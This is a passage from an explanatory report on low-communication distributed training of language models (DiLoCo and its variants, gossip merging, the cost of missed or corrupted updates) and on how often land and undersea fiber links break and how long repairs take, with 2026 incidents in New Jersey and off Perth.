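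Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and two sites move it to 9.6 and 9.8. Their outer gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Plain averaging would give 9.7. Nesterov momentum gives about 9.6 in the first round, when v starts at zero. If the average is 0.3 again in the next round, the parameter moves by 0.57, nearly twice as far as the sites moved it on average. The outer optimizer takes longer steps when successive rounds move the parameter in the same direction.

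The main experiment used eight sites, a model with 150 million parameters and 500 local steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run that took the same time, used the same amount of data and communicated 500 times as often. Another run used the same amount of computing for eight times as many small steps and reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long.

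Douillard and colleagues also simulated failed exchanges. In each round, every site had a fixed chance of being left out, and a site that was left out continued training from its own parameters. Even with a 50 percent chance and different kinds of text at each site, the final perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse. But random omissions are mostly short. At 50 percent, a site has a 0.4 percent chance of missing all of the next eight rounds, while a cut cable would keep the same site out round after round.

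In Epoch AI's 23-site example, 500 local steps would take 40 minutes. A break that began and ended between two exchanges would not disrupt training, but such long rounds may reduce the quality of larger models too much. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ten billion tokens. Increasing the number of local steps between exchanges from 100 to 500 raised perplexity from 18.65 to 22.67. The run was so short that the longer rounds allowed only about 38 exchanges, so a full-length run might suffer less.

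### Spreading the exchange over time

The original DiLoCo sends the whole outer gradient at once, and every site waits for the result. Average traffic falls by a factor of H, but the links still need high peak capacity. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes.

One method divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn, so that less data is on the link at any moment. With two fragments, each exchanged every 100 training steps, the first is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. In a 24-layer model with three layers to a fragment, peak traffic was one-eighth as high as when the whole model was exchanged at once.

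The sites also kept training while a fragment was in transit, and merged the result some steps later. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2 percent. The paper recommends a delay of no more than five steps. At several seconds per step, that would give standard routing software enough time to route traffic around a dead link without leaving any processor idle.

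The last change was to send each number in the outer gradient with 4 bits instead of 32, though the receiving sites still added the numbers at full precision. Reducing the precision did no measurable harm, while leaving out some of the numbers instead was significantly worse.

Together, these changes reduced the traffic for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens from 4,418 terabytes to 11, with the same final loss. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the run would take just under nine hours, compared with 1,097 hours for synchronous training. However, most of the paper's experiments used only two sites. The method also still merges by all-reduce, which needs no central server but means that one missing site can hold up the others.

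### Independent learners and a syncer

In April, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The team explains the choice by analogy with a rule from database design. When a network splits, a system can keep all its copies identical or keep working, but not both. Synchronous training stops to keep the copies identical, while Decoupled DiLoCo keeps working and lets them differ for a while.

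The computers form several learners, each a group of chips with a complete copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, holds the official version and merges the learners' work as follows:

1. After every step, each learner sends the syncer a short report of the steps and tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This number is the quorum.
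3. If there is time, the syncer waits a little longer for others to report. This extra time is the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges the copies and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends out the result. Each learner replaces its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, and never stops training to wait for it.

The experiments used 24 fragments and merged one at every step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps. The usual quorum was one. Each merge had two steps' time to finish, which determined how long the grace window could be:

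slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

If each step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes one second, and merging and sending take four, the slack is five seconds. The syncer uses only part of it, leaving a safety margin.

A quorum of one works badly without the grace window. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, the syncer often merged one learner at a time, and the model's average score on text benchmarks was 51.4. Waiting for all eight learners raised the score to 54.4 but wasted 16 percent of the computing time. Using a quorum of one with the grace window raised the score to 55.3 and wasted no computing time.

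The syncer also has to decide how much each copy counts. Its formula is:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

If learner A handled 24 million tokens in 24 steps, and learner B lost half its chips and handled only 12 million in 24 steps, A gets four times B's weight. The formula gives B less weight both because it handled fewer tokens in total and because each of its steps used fewer examples and so counts as less reliable.

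With plain averaging, the size of the update would also depend on the number of learners. The learners' outer gradients are nearly perpendicular, so averaging more of them gives a shorter result. The average of eight equally long gradients is only about 35 percent as long as each one, and the average of four is 50 percent as long. Losing half the learners would therefore make the shared model take steps about 40 percent longer. The team avoids this for most of the model by averaging the gradients' lengths and directions separately.

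### How a lost learner rejoins

After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly old parameters, which the normal cycle replaces fragment by fragment. If the interruption was long, the learner has to restart from another learner's copy. It connects to the syncer, notes the time stamp on the next fragment that arrives, and then requests parameters and optimizer data from a healthy learner. The healthy learner sends them once it has received a fragment with the same time stamp. The returning learner stores any new fragments that arrive from the syncer during the transfer and applies them once the transfer finishes.

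All this has to happen within 24 of the syncer's steps. The copy contains three numbers for every parameter, so sending it adds an eighth of the model's size to the traffic at each step, on top of the usual one twenty-fourth. The link therefore has to carry four times its usual load, or the other learners may have to pause. A repaired cable with a quarter of its former capacity might be good enough for ordinary training but too slow for a learner to return quickly.

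A learner cut off by a broken cable keeps training, unlike one whose chips have failed. If it trained alone for 240 steps while the others received updates every 24, the weighting formula would give it ten times the weight of an equally fast learner, even though its parameters had drifted much farther from the shared model. Sending it through the recovery procedure avoids the excess weight but discards everything it learned while cut off.

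### Testing with failed chips

The team simulated chips that each failed once a year on average. With 1.2 million of them, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The team trained a five-billion-parameter model on far fewer real chips, reducing the batch size whenever chips were missing in the simulation.

Goodput, the share of computing time spent on useful training steps, was 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners, 58 percent for synchronous training that could drop a broken group of chips and continue, and 27 percent for synchronous training that could not. Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), uses the 27 percent figure for its comparison. The models were about equally good, with average text scores of 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for the better synchronous method.

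The gain comes from stopping fewer machines when a chip fails. In a synchronous run, all the other machines wait while the software reorganizes them. When the machines are split among eight learners, only about an eighth of them wait.

These simulated failures were independent chip failures, not cut cables or attacks. A cut cable could isolate several learners at once, including some that operators had counted on as replacements. Google DeepMind also reports that training continued after entire learners were lost, which is closer to what a cut does to a single site. But the Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports no experiment in which a long-distance link or the syncer failed.

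The most direct evidence about slow links comes from a different run, in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions (the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains). The regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable over existing internet connections between data centers. Training went about as fast as with all the learners in one data center, because each merge finished within one training step.

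Synchronous training over the same connections was more than 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived," since nobody would attempt a large synchronous run without first arranging much more capacity. Compared with synchronous training on a dedicated network such as Microsoft's, Decoupled DiLoCo would be little or no faster while all the fiber worked. Its main benefits would be lower fiber costs and the ability to continue a run on much poorer links.

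### If the syncer is lost

The syncer resembles the hub of Baran's centralized network, since every learner depends on it for merging. If it were lost, the learners would keep training, because they never wait for it, but each would be producing a separate model. The longer this lasted, the harder the models would be to merge and the more work the developer might have to throw away.

Decoupled DiLoCo relies mainly on a syncer that is unlikely to fail. The syncer does simple arithmetic, needs far less memory than a learner and runs on ordinary processors, which the paper describes as more stable than AI chips. It is also split into shards, one for each learner. If a learner fails, its shard stays in place and the syncer gives the missing copy a weight of zero.

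This sharding spreads the work but does not provide spares, because the shards combine their results by all-reduce, which needs every shard. In its bandwidth calculations, the team places a ring all-reduce between data centers, which suggests that each shard sits near its learner. If so, a cable cut that isolates one site could remove a shard as well as a learner and block merging for everyone, even if enough learners had reported for a quorum. Putting all the shards in one building would avoid that failure, but a fire or a cable cut there would take the whole syncer offline.

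Suppose a network partition leaves a working syncer connected to only one of eight learners. With a quorum of one, it keeps updating the official model with an eighth of the computing power, while the other seven learners train copies that go unmerged. A quorum of five would stop the isolated syncer from updating the model, and the operators could then start a new syncer among the seven. But merging would also halt if four learners failed for ordinary reasons, so a quorum of one is better suited to frequent chip failures.

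Recovery is still much easier than replacing a destroyed national command post, because every learner has a complete, fairly recent copy of the model and restarting from it requires no special authority. The system also saves checkpoints without pausing the run. The syncer marks its messages so that every part saves its state at a compatible point. A developer could keep a second copy of the syncer's data elsewhere, consisting of two numbers per parameter, the official value and the running total v. For a 12-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, sending that copy over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would take about two and a half minutes.

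### Merging without a center

In gossip methods, each site averages its parameters with one or a few others, and changes spread through the network over several rounds. No site has to hold the official model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested a version in which random pairs of sites average with each other. For M sites, the expected share of the disagreement that remains after one round of pairing, measured by squared distance from the overall average, is:

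(M − 2) / (2 × (M − 1))

With eight sites, this is about 43 percent. Averaging alone would leave 8 percent after three rounds, but the sites also train between rounds, which creates new disagreement.

The loss in quality was small with eight sites. After 30 billion tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.83 with pairwise gossip, 15.52 with ordinary DiLoCo and 14.85 with synchronous training. The loss grew with the number of sites. With 16 sites, and after only ten billion tokens, perplexity was 22.24 with gossip and 19.99 with DiLoCo.

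In exchange, a failed connection affects only the pair that was using it. The researchers simulated communication that failed 5 percent of the time and calculated how busy the processors would stay. DiLoCo lost computing time because all-reduce had to restart after each failure, while the purely pairwise method lost none. Their other versions do better on quality but still use all-reduce for part of the exchange. The simulation covered only computing time, not the quality of a model trained through the failures, and the researchers list correlated delays as an unsolved problem.

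*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case for exchanges between neighbors. A slow machine delays only its neighbors, as long as the software can skip or reschedule a failed exchange. Slower machines also do fewer local steps, so the faster ones don't have to wait for them.

A partition is still a problem for gossip, because each group would settle on its own model. When the link came back, the operators would have to choose one or find a way to combine them.

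Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *When Does Freshness Weighting Help Decentralised Language-Model Training?*, studied what to do when an absent participant returns. Suppose participant A is away for eight rounds while participant B keeps training. Ordinary averaging would give A's old copy of the model half the weight and undo much of B's progress. Their rule halves a copy's weight for each round of lag, so A's copy gets about 0.4 percent.

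They tested the rule by adapting a seven-billion-parameter model to eight kinds of question across 100 simulated participants. In one schedule, based on records of when smartphones were available, participants were offline for 82 percent of rounds. With ordinary averaging, these absences lowered accuracy by 1.22 percentage points, and the rule recovered 0.72 of those points. In another schedule, participants were offline almost as much, but the average absence lasted about ten rounds instead of 46, and accuracy fell by only 0.50 points. The schedules differed in other ways too, so the length of the absences may not explain the entire gap.

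Even so, the loss was modest for participants that were absent most of the time. The experiment adapted an already trained model to specific tasks, which is probably easier than training one from scratch.

### What missed and damaged updates cost

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) examines how good a long-distance fiber link has to be for DiLoCo. Engineers normally design such links to deliver error-free data 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Reddy simulated four sites and a hub joined by links of this type and varied how often updates failed to arrive.

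The main measurements come from a very small neural network with 22,000 parameters, which Reddy trained eight times for each setting. The penalty is the increase in final loss compared with a perfect link:

| Share of rounds each site missed | Penalty with short outages | Penalty with long outages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% ± 1.3 | 0.4% ± 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.4% ± 1.1 | 3.8% ± 1.7 |
| 21 to 25% | 6.7% ± 1.7 | 15.9% ± 3.9 |

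The penalty for missing 2 percent of rounds is too small to distinguish from zero. At the highest rate of missed rounds in the table, downtime did more than twice as much damage when it came in long stretches as when the same amount was scattered. A site that misses many rounds in a row drifts much farther than one that misses a single round and returns only slightly out of date.

This experiment does not show that a two-day cable repair would be harmless, even though two days is 2 percent of a 100-day run. The experiment lasted only 80 rounds, so 2 percent amounted to one or two missed rounds per site. In a run that exchanged updates every 40 minutes, a one-day repair would make a site miss 36 rounds in a row.

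Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters. Missing 20 percent of rounds raised its loss by 2.0 percent when outages lasted about one round and by 2.2 percent when they lasted about eight. The difference between short and long outages almost disappeared, but each setting was run only once, for 50 rounds, which is far too short to finish training the model.

Relaxing the availability requirement from 99.999 percent to 98 percent would let a 1,000-kilometer link carry only 6 percent more updates, while using 5 bits per number instead of 16 would triple the number. Developers therefore have little reason to order less reliable fiber, even if their software could tolerate it.

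Damaged updates were far more dangerous than missing ones. In the format Reddy tested, each group of 32 numbers shares a scale that determines their size. An error in an ordinary bit makes one number somewhat wrong, but an error in the scale can make all 32 far too large, and the outer optimizer then adds them to the model.

Errors in 1 percent of the ordinary bits did no visible harm to the language model, but errors in one scale bit per million ended the run. A 70-million-parameter update contains about 17.5 million scale bits, so that rate damages 17 or 18 of them in each update a site sends. In the small network, an error rate of one in a thousand ruined all eight runs when the errors were scattered, but none when they came in long bursts, because the bursts hit far fewer groups.

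Some damage also accumulates slowly. With light error protection, each site received a slightly different version of every update. The penalty was only 0.8 percent after 40 rounds, which a short test could easily miss, but it grew to 28.6 percent after 640. Sending all the sites an exact copy of the model every ten rounds reduced the penalty to 0.9 percent.

Sites can protect against damaged data by checking each block on arrival and discarding any that fail. A dangerous error then becomes a missed update, which DiLoCo tolerates well. Similarly, in the 2010 Minuteman fault, a control center that transmitted at the wrong time did more harm than a silent one would have. Ordinary data links already check and correct the data they carry, so accidental corruption is mainly a risk for designs that weaken this protection to gain speed.

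All of Reddy's results come from simulation, and some assumptions about how links fade and fail are not based on measurements of a real network. Only the small neural network was trained to completion. The results are useful for comparing types of failure, but the percentages could be quite different for a large language model.

The timing of an outage also matters. *DBLP* (2026), which studies data transport for training that exchanges gradients at every step, simulated the loss of 40 to 80 percent of gradients. This hardly slowed learning in the middle and final phases, but early in training it slowed learning substantially and left a noticeable gap in accuracy. *Agora* also describes a learning curve that was jagged early in its eight-billion-parameter run and smoother later. The copies were most sensitive to incomplete averaging at the start because the parameters were changing fastest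 then.

Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained a small language model. Reducing the weight of outdated copies lowered perplexity by 13.5 percent after 900 rounds from a random start. From their most mature starting point, the reduction was 2.0 percent under one outage schedule. Early outages may therefore do the most harm, but they are also the easiest to undo, because a developer who loses a link on the third day of a run can go back to a checkpoint and repeat at most three days of work.

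### Evidence from larger models

Decoupled DiLoCo compares the quality of its models with that of synchronously trained ones at sizes up to nine billion parameters, and cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. The model in Epoch AI's example has 72 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centers. The distances between those data centers are not public. They consider it unclear whether methods that communicate rarely can keep up with the most advanced conventional training. A company that trains on several sites is not necessarily using DiLoCo, since it can also link the sites with enough fiber for synchronous training.

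In small experiments, Decoupled DiLoCo matched synchronous training at two, five and nine billion parameters, and the team says its relative performance improves with scale. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that 1,000 local steps per round did little harm to a 160-million-parameter model but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. These findings are compatible because Decoupled DiLoCo merges each fragment every 24 steps rather than every 1,000. Frequent merging may work well for very large models even if long periods of separate training do not. In that case, large runs could use slow links but would still lose much of a site's work in a long outage.

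Companies have good reasons to keep their best training methods secret, so a method could be in use at a much larger scale than any published test. For now, the evidence is strong that DiLoCo works over ordinary internet capacity at around ten billion parameters, but there is much less evidence about how well it would handle a week-long break in a run a thousand times larger.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

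After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts can take a large share of the computing and is easy to divide among sites. Each site needs a copy of the model and some tasks, and can produce attempts without exchanging gradients with the other sites.

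The attempts are also small compared with a large model. Suppose a site produces a million of them, each 10,000 tokens long. At 32 bits per token, that is 320 billion bits, which a link of 5 gigabits per second can carry in about a minute. The site also needs to receive updated parameters from time to time. At 16 bits per parameter, the same link can carry a copy of a 12-billion-parameter model in about 38 seconds, but a 72-trillion-parameter model would take more than two and a half days. For a model that large, sending out the updated parameters is harder than collecting the attempts.

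If the link breaks, the remote site can keep generating attempts with its copy of the model and send them later, though they become less useful as the main model changes. Meanwhile, the central site, which updates the main model, can continue with attempts from other sites. Losing the central site, or every path to it, would stop the learning, just as losing the syncer would stop merging. The central site could still train synchronously inside one building, where its links are short.

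Kryś and colleagues also judge the stages after initial training to be particularly well suited to scattered computers with limited communication. But when the startup Prime Intellect used computers in many places for the reinforcement learning of its INTELLECT-2 model, later tests suggested that the new model was worse than the one it started from. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause could be the scattered training or a more general weakness in how researchers were doing reinforcement learning at the time.

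## Cable breaks on land and at sea

A training run needs more tolerance for broken links when fiber breaks more often or takes longer to repair. Crews can often fix a cut on land within a day. At sea, a ship has to lift the cable from the seabed, and the wait for the ship can last weeks or months. Accidents cause most undersea faults, but telling an accident from sabotage can take a long time.

### Why separate carriers share a trench

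Most long-distance fiber on land runs through conduits, buried pipes that can hold several cables. Laying a conduit requires a right of way, meaning legal permission to use a strip of land. Railroads, highways and pipelines already occupy long, continuous strips, so a telephone company that follows one can negotiate with a single owner instead of thousands.

Sharing also saves money, because a carrier that can pull its cable through an existing conduit avoids digging, which makes up almost nine-tenths of the cost of Epoch AI's route. Carriers lease strands from one another too, so a customer who buys a circuit from each of two companies may get two strands in the same cable.

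Light fades as it travels through glass, so long fiber routes need amplifiers. On land these usually stand in small huts 50 to 60 miles apart. A 700-mile route, about the distance between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, would need around a dozen. Each hut runs on electric power, with batteries or a generator as backup. If the main power and the backup both fail, the signal stops there even though the cable is intact, and carriers that share the hut all lose service.

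Ramakrishnan Durairajan, Paul Barford, Joel Sommers and Walter Willinger measured how much US carriers share in *InterTubes* (2015), a study of the country's long-haul fiber. They built their map in four steps:

1. They began with nine providers that had published detailed maps of their routes.
2. They checked those routes against public records, such as permits and right-of-way agreements.
3. They added eleven providers whose maps showed only which cities they connected, and placed each connection along a likely route.
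4. They searched the public records again for evidence of which providers used which conduits.

The finished map had 273 nodes, mostly cities, and 542 conduits. Counting each provider's connections separately gave 2,411 links, so the average conduit carried fiber for more than four of the 20 providers. About 90 percent of conduits served at least two providers, 63 percent served at least three, and just over half served at least four. A dozen conduits served nearly all 20.

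The third step may have exaggerated the sharing, because it tended to place poorly documented links on routes the researchers already knew about. The map is also more than a decade old, so it doesn't show where Microsoft and others have since laid fiber for AI. But digging is still expensive, and new cables often follow the same roads and railroads.

The study also found that carriers could reduce the risk by avoiding the dozen most crowded conduits and using other existing ones instead. This would usually add only one or two conduits to a path.

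### The cut beside a New Jersey railroad

On September 21, 2026, a construction crew dug up a Verizon fiber cable beside a rail line in New Jersey. The cable was a backup for the Philadelphia center that guides planes into and out of Newark, Teterboro and Philadelphia airports. Airlines canceled hundreds of flights (Randall, 2026, *Severed fiber line causes major flight delays in Northeast*).

Airways Magazine's *FAA Ground Stops Hit Five Northeast Airports After Circuit Failure* gives the sequence of events. According to Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the center's primary circuit failed that morning. Officials discovered the cut when the system switched to the backup. Planes stopped landing at Newark at about 9:40 a.m., and NJ Transit, the state's public transport agency, said the cut happened at about 9:45. The FAA halted flights to the center's three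 airports around 10:00 a.m. and to Kennedy and LaGuardia around 1:00 p.m.

On this account, the center had two paths and lost both to separate faults on the same morning. Nothing in the reports indicates that the paths shared a trench. But the failed primary was also a Verizon circuit, and Verizon said its facilities were "fully functional up to that point," apparently meaning until the crew cut the cable. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier failure of the primary and leaves some doubt about whether the two faults were independent.

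Two independent faults can overlap by bad luck. Suppose each circuit fails once a year, and a break in the backup takes 13 hours to repair. The chance that a failure of the primary falls within those hours is:

13 / 8,760 ≈ 0.15 percent

Both circuits in a pair would then fail together about once in 670 years, but an agency with 300 such pairs should expect this about every two years. If nobody noticed a broken backup for 30 days, the chance would rise to about 8 percent a year for each pair, or once in 12 years. Newsday's editorial *1 cable, crippling chaos for airports* (2026) complained that the cut went undetected. The reported times suggest that it went undetected for only minutes, so better monitoring of the backup would probably not have helped much, though a third path might have.

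The government had recently improved the backup. After outages in 2025, the Department of Transportation added a fiber cable between Philadelphia and New York, according to KSL's *Fiber cut by construction crew leads to ground stop and delays*. Newsday reported that the backup system included newly installed fiber. A digger can cut new fiber as easily as old copper, although the fiber is more reliable in many ways.

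Everyone involved has described the cut as an accident, but they disagree about who was to blame. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first accused an Amtrak crew. The next day, NJ Transit said that its own crew had cut the cable while working 10 feet from the utility markings (Kriegstein, 2026, *Flight fiasco lingers as delays at JFK, LaGuardia and EWR persist*). It was investigating whether the markings were in the wrong place. Verizon said that its cables were where they should have been and that contractors were responsible for requesting correct markings.

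Bedford expected the fiber repair to take about 13 hours. Crews also tried to replace the failed primary circuit that day, but the replacement did not work. At 6:04 p.m., a little over eight hours after the cut, Duffy announced that the lines were working again but did not say which one crews had restored.

### How quickly fiber on land comes back

To find a break, engineers send a pulse of light down the fiber and time its reflection:

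distance to the break = speed of light in the fiber × time for the echo / 2

Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass, so an echo that returns after one millisecond comes from a break 100 km away. A crew then drives there, digs up the damaged section, inserts a new piece of cable and fuses every strand at both ends. A 288-strand cable needs 576 joins, or 48 if the crew can fuse 12 strands at a time.

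Some repairs are faster than the one in New Jersey. In August 2026, Verizon reported that vandals had cut several cables in Southern California, interrupting mobile and internet service. According to Sharma (2026), in *Verizon suffers another outage, this time after fiber cables were cut*, the company expected to restore service within a couple of hours, though the repair may have taken longer. If Verizon was right about the cause, the cuts were deliberate, but the company described them as theft and vandalism and did not suggest a political motive.

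These times make it possible to estimate how often accidents would interrupt the loop of 23 data centers in Epoch AI's example. An old US figure, quoted in Wayne Grover's textbook *Mesh-Based Survivable Networks* (2003), is three cuts a year for every 1,000 miles of long-distance fiber. The loop is about 3,000 miles long, so it would suffer about nine cuts a year, or 2.5 in a 100-day run. If each repair takes 13 hours, the chance that a second cut comes before crews have repaired the first is:

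9 × 13 / 8,760 ≈ 1.3 percent

With 2.5 cuts expected during the run, the chance that the network splits is about 3 percent. Without the link that closes the loop, every cut would split the network, and a run that needed all 23 sites would stop for about 30 hours in total. At the earlier estimate of $100 million to $120 million a day, the stoppage would cost roughly $125 million to $150 million.

The loop looks much less safe if its cables share trenches. Suppose both cables at each site run through the same trench for the last five miles, for a total of 115 shared miles. The chance of a cut somewhere along those miles during the run is about 9 percent, and any such cut would isolate a site. The network would therefore be about three times as likely to be split this way as by independent cuts on the rest of the loop.

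### How undersea cables work and fail

An undersea cable comes ashore at a landing point, where it joins the land network. Traditionally, it ran through a manhole on the beach to a nearby landing station that held the cable's optical equipment and power supply. Operators now often put the optical equipment in a data center and keep only a small power hut near the beach, according to Kang (2026) in *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair*, a study funded by an Australian government center. Several cables may use the same stretch of coast, so cables that are far apart in mid-ocean can run close together for their last few dozen kilometers.

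An undersea cable contains copper as well as glass. Ipregistry's *Two Cables, One Weekend* (2026), a blog article from an internet data company, explains that stations on shore apply thousands of volts to a copper conductor to power amplifiers every 60 to 100 km. If something damages the insulation and seawater reaches the copper, current leaks into the sea, which engineers call a shunt fault. The glass may be intact, and operators can sometimes keep the cable working for months by adjusting the voltage from each end. If they can't, the amplifiers lose power and all traffic stops.

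A shunt fault also helps engineers find the damage, because they can calculate the length of copper between the shore and the leak from its electrical resistance.

Undersea cables suffer about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. Ipregistry cites an industry estimate that fishing gear and anchors cause 70 to 80 percent of them. Dragging anchors cause about a third of breaks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Suspicious Subsea Cable Breaks Prompt Calls for Investigation in Australia* (2026). Storms, undersea landslides and equipment failures cause others.

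In CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*, the network researcher Geoff Huston counts 607 cable systems in service, totaling about 1.5 million km. The average system therefore has a fault roughly every three or four years. Grover's break rate for fiber on land is about 14 to 19 times the undersea rate per mile of cable, but undersea damage takes far longer to repair.

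### Two faults off Perth

On Saturday, August 8, 2026, the Indigo West cable between Perth and Singapore developed a shunt fault and stopped carrying traffic. Indigo Central, which runs from Perth to Sydney, developed one later that day or the next. Both faults were in a protection zone off Perth where ships may not anchor or trawl.

News reports described the two faulty cables as being among the 16 that connect Australia to the world. *When cable faults raise security concerns* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, says that about 16 cables carry 99 percent of the country's international traffic. But Indigo Central, one of the two, joins two Australian cities, so the faults directly severed only one route abroad. Most Australians apparently noticed nothing, because operators sent the traffic over other cables.

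Bevan Slattery, the chief executive of Subco, which holds capacity on both cables, reported a suspicious or coincidental ship movement nearby and asked the Australian Federal Police to investigate. A tanker had been going back and forth over the cable zone in calm weather. Windward, a company that analyzes ship movements, found that the tanker had crossed the cable corridor repeatedly after entering Australian waters on July 28. A radar satellite also imaged it on the cable route.

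That image is weaker evidence than it seems, because the satellite took it at 21:42 UTC on August 8, about ten hours after a carrier had reported Indigo West completely down. The ship's tracking signals are more relevant to the earlier hours, but they show only where the ship was, not whether its anchor was on the seabed. Windward described its finding as a correlation and not an attribution.

If the two cables failed independently, each at the average world rate, they would fail within a day of each other only about once in 2,000 years, and far less often at nearly the same place. A common cause is therefore much more likely than coincidence, but it need not be sabotage, since one anchor could have damaged both cables by accident.

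Heavy shipping traffic can also put several cables at risk at once. *Ship happens*, by Vocus, which owns another Perth–Singapore cable, describes earlier damage that coincided with a surge in shipping after cyclonic weather diverted vessels from their usual routes. The weather off Perth was calm, but Indigo West may already have been damaged. According to Ipregistry, its operators had planned to repair a shunt fault in late July but postponed the work. The status reports do not indicate whether that fault contributed to the August failure.

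The cables had no sensors to record the moment of damage, so investigators need to examine the damaged sections. Investigators were assuming sabotage, according to *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* (Greenbaum, 2026), but the police said only that they were assessing a report of a potential crime. That was still the position on September 22, according to *Major Cable Breaks Between Perth and Singapore Reported in Indonesian Waters* (Mok, 2026). The published evidence supports suspicion of sabotage but does not confirm it.

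In an earlier case in the same zone, police charged the captain of a container ship over about $1.5 million in damage to the Australia–Singapore Cable in August 2021, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Ship captain charged over underwater cable damage off Perth*. There was no suggestion of a foreign plot. The police believed it was their first prosecution for that alleged offense.

### Waiting for a repair ship

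The crew of a cable ship finds the fault, hooks the cable and cuts it. They raise both ends, join a new section between them on deck, and lower the repaired cable to the seabed. The operator has to switch off the power during this work, so any traffic the damaged cable was still carrying stops. An Australian carrier warned customers that repairs to the Indigo West cable might interrupt service for up to three days.

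Repairing a cable at sea takes much less time than preparing for the repair. Indigo West had also failed on December 3, 2025. GSL's *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* (2025) scheduled 58 days from the failure to the end of the repair, with only the last week for the repair itself. The operators first needed permits from Indonesia and then had to bring in a ship. Crews fixed the break ahead of schedule, on January 19, 2026, according to *Indigo West Cable Restored To Full Service* (2026).

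Cable owners share the cost of repair ships through regional maintenance agreements. About 22 ships worldwide can repair undersea cables, or one for every seven to nine faults in an average year (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026, *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*). Ipregistry counts fewer than 20 ships that only do repairs, many of them more than 30 years old. The fleet can keep up when faults are scattered, but not when several happen in one region at once.

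After the August faults near Perth, operators first expected a repair ship on August 26, then on August 30, and expected the repair to be finished by September 4. On September 4 the Australia–Singapore Cable broke too, in Indonesian waters thousands of kilometers from the Perth faults. Mok reports that Vocus agreed to let the ship repair Indigo West first, by about October 24, so that one direct route would be working before the crew shut down the other. The ship would then repair the Australia–Singapore Cable by about November 4.

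Long repairs make it much more likely that a second cable will fail before the first is fixed. A cable that fails 0.3 times a year has about a 0.04 percent chance of failing during a 13-hour repair to its neighbor, but about a 6 percent chance during a 77-day repair. Two undersea cables can therefore give much less protection than two land routes, even if their owners have separated them perfectly.

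| Break | Cause | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California, August 2026 | Vandalism, according to Verizon | A couple of hours expected |
| New Jersey, September 2026 | Accident | 13 hours expected for the fiber |
| Indigo West, December 2025 | Not stated | 47 days |
| Indigo West, August 2026 | Unknown, with sabotage suspected | 77 days expected |
| Australia–Singapore Cable, September 2026 | Unknown | 61 days expected |
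| Five Vietnamese cables, early 2023 | Not stated | Nine months for full restoration |
| Tonga, 2022 | Volcanic eruption | Five weeks of isolation, and almost 18 months for full restoration |

The effect on users depends largely on what other paths they have. Tonga was isolated, but Vietnam stayed connected after losing about 75 percent of its undersea capacity in 2023. Ipregistry reports that in the same week as the Perth faults, an operator switched off the only fiber link to Russia's Kamchatka peninsula to replace a section that coastal erosion threatened. About 300,000 people lost nearly all broadband and mobile data for two days.

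### Obstacles in wartime

Kang distinguishes slow repairs from repairs that never start. More ships and faster permits can shorten the wait in peacetime. In a conflict, a ship's owner may refuse to send it, or a government may forbid it to help a particular country. No country in Oceania, including Australia, owns a specialized repair ship, so they all depend on companies with a commercial reason to come.

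A repair ship also needs a trained crew, the right spare cable, insurance that covers a war zone, and permission to work in the waters where the damage is. Nikolich and Gallo point out that one of the three companies handling repairs in a large part of the Pacific is controlled by the Chinese state. It has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. In a war with the United States, China could delay American repairs by keeping the company's ships in port. The US Navy retired its own cable ship in 2025. Nikolich and Gallo argue that the US government has no plan for deciding which cables to repair first if many fail.

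Repair ships would also be slow targets, since they can't easily move away while holding a cable. Fighting can damage cables accidentally too. In 2024, a Houthi missile crippled a cargo ship, which then drifted through the Red Sea with its anchor down and cut three cables.

### Suspected and proven sabotage

Some places have far more cable faults than the world average. Huston reports that the two cables between Taiwan and its Matsu Islands broke 27 times from 2018 to 2022. That is 2.7 breaks per cable each year, eight to eleven times the average for a cable system. The Taiwan Strait is shallow and busy, so fishing and anchoring would cause some of the excess anyway. The Baltic is also shallow, and Huston counts 11 disruptions to cables and pipelines there since 2023.

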